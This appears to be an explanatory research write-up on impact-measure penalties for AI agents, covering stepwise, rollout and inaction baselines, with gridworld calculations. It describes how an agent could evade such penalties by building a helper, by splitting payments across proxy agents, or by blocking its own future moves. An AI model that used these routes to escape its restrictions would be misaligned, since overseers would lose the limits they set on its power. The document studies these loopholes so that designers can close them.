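According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can build a helper to get around a measure that penalizes it for gaining abilities, because the helper's new abilities don't belong to the agent. This doesn't work if the measure penalizes the agent for losing abilities. Naiff and Goel add that the agent must give up control once the helper starts to act, or the helper's actions would count as the agent's.

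Krakovna replied that Armstrong had shown only that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses delayed effects, whether or not the agent builds a helper. With rollouts, the agent compares the outcome of building the helper and then waiting k steps to the outcome of waiting k + 1 steps. Only the first outcome includes what the helper does in those k steps.

In a related example from Armstrong, building the helper still incurred no penalty, because the auxiliary goal rewarded only the agent itself for pressing a red button, and the helper never went near that button. Krakovna thought a designer could choose better goals, such as one that rewards any state except the one before the helper existed. If the agent waits, it never earns this reward, but if it builds a helper, the helper soon changes something, which earns the reward. The designer would need to recognize only the starting state,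 without defining what a helper is.

Armstrong answered that a penalty for building a helper is enough only if it is larger than the penalty for doing the task in the ordinary way. Once the helper exists, the agent receives no further penalty, and an intelligent helper may be able to control its effects on the auxiliary rewards very precisely. Doing nothing forever would still carry a smaller penalty. But designers want the agent to act, so they set the weight of the penalty low enough to allow it, and building a helper may then be the lowest-penalty way to act.

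Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave the winding road as a reason why building a helper might lower the agent's total penalty. In our example, the agent incurs a penalty of 0.41 at every bend for steering. If it builds a second driver at the first bend, its penalty there is at most 1, because each goal's rollout value can rise only from 0 to 1. After that, a no-op no longer leads to a crash, since the second driver is steering. From the third bend onwards, the agent's total penalty is lower than it would have been without the helper, and by the tenth it is at least 3.1 points lower.

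By the end of the exchange, the two largely agreed that rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that begins when the agent builds the helper. Armstrong still objected that limits on what the agent *could* do then become limits on what the helper *actually does*. In the example, the helper must not press the red button, but it is allowed to acquire the ability to teleport, which the penalty would have kept the agent from acquiring.

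Armstrong also recommended using the same policy for the baseline step and the rollouts, because a helper can escape every restriction if the two differ. This counts against Lindner and colleagues' suggestion of rolling out the agent's own policy while keeping inaction as the baseline.

A contract faces a similar problem. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* stops an agent from avoiding tolls by splitting one large action into many small ones. The contract keeps a running total E of the agent's exposure, such as the money it has paid out, within a boundary such as one company and one month. Each action then costs

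Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

where ΔE is the exposure that the action adds and Φ is a function that never decreases. When these tolls are added up, the intermediate terms cancel. With Φ(E) = E²/1000, a payment of €1,000 costs 1,000 units, and so do ten payments of €100. But if the agent passes half of the money to a helper with a running total of its own, each of them pays 250, and the cost falls to 500.

The paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover payments through proxy agents. The contract has to treat agents under common control as a group, so someone needs to decide what counts as a helper.

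### An agent that limits itself

An agent can also change the comparison without a helper, by restricting its own future actions. Armstrong illustrated this with another gridworld. A robot earns r the first time it stands on a blue button, eight squares away. The only auxiliary goal gives p for standing on a red button, which is seven squares from the start and three squares south of the path's midpoint. Whenever the robot moves from n squares away from the red button to m squares away, the stepwise penalty is

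p · |γ^n − γ^m|

On the short path, the robot's distance from the red button falls from seven squares to three and then rises to seven again. The penalties for approaching add up to p(γ^3 − γ^7), and moving away adds the same amount. A long path of 46 steps keeps the robot at least seven squares from the red button and takes it as far as 30 squares away.

Now suppose the robot blocks its own southward movement for 40 turns, without using up a step. To reach the red button, it would have to wait out the block on the square above and then go south three times, which takes 43 turns. The penalty for the block is therefore p(γ^7 − γ^43). From then on, the robot can walk to the blue button without further penalty, because the wait for the red button is the same whether the robot takes a step or stands still.

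With r = 2, p = 1 and the penalties added up without discounting, the totals are these:

| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Total, γ = 0.8 | Total, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short path | 2γ^8 | 2(γ^3 − γ^7) | −0.27 | 1.01 |
| Long path | 2γ^46 | 2(γ^7 − γ^30) | −0.42 | −0.78 |
| Block southward moves, then short path | 2γ^8 | γ^7 − γ^43 | 0.13 | 0.74 |

At γ = 0.8, neither path is worth taking on its own, but the robot sets out if it can block its southward moves first. It was never going to walk south to the red button, so the block doesn't change its route. The robot loses 0.21 by blocking those moves but avoids 0.60 in penalties for abilities it would never have used. Armstrong calls this time-inconsistent because the robot has a reason to restrict its own later moves before it sets out.

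The result depends on the discount factor. Blocking beats the short path only when γ is below about 0.906, and at 0.95 the short path wins easily. It also depends on the layout. If the block lasts long enough, blocking wins whenever

γ^k < 2/3

where k is the number of squares by which the path approaches the red button before moving away again. Here k is 4. At γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues favoured in their gridworlds, k would have to be at least 102. Those gridworlds were far too small for that, but a warehouse or a city might not be.

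One commenter pointed out that AUP's penalty has the Markov property, which normally makes an agent time-consistent. The inconsistency appears because the description of the environment doesn't include the block. A designer could add the block to the state, but the reward would then depend on whether the robot had blocked a move it didn't need. Another commenter thought such behaviour might sometimes be useful, for example if an agent increased its power only in one narrow way to avoid a penalty for gaining power in general.

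The starting-state and initial inaction baselines create a similar incentive. In both baselines, the robot stays seven squares from the red button, so the penalty for being n squares away is p · |γ^7 − γ^n| at every step. At γ = 0.8, the penalties on the short path total 1.04, and the robot scores −0.71. If the robot could restrict itself so that the red button was always exactly seven turns away, it would incur no penalty and score 0.34. The 40-turn block would be too strong, since it would lead to a penalty of about 0.21 at each step.

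A never-activated baseline gives the robot no reason to block a southward move if the measure is based on features of the world, such as air pressure or the price of steel. Blocking the move changes none of these features, and the comparison world contains no robot whose abilities the agent would have to match.
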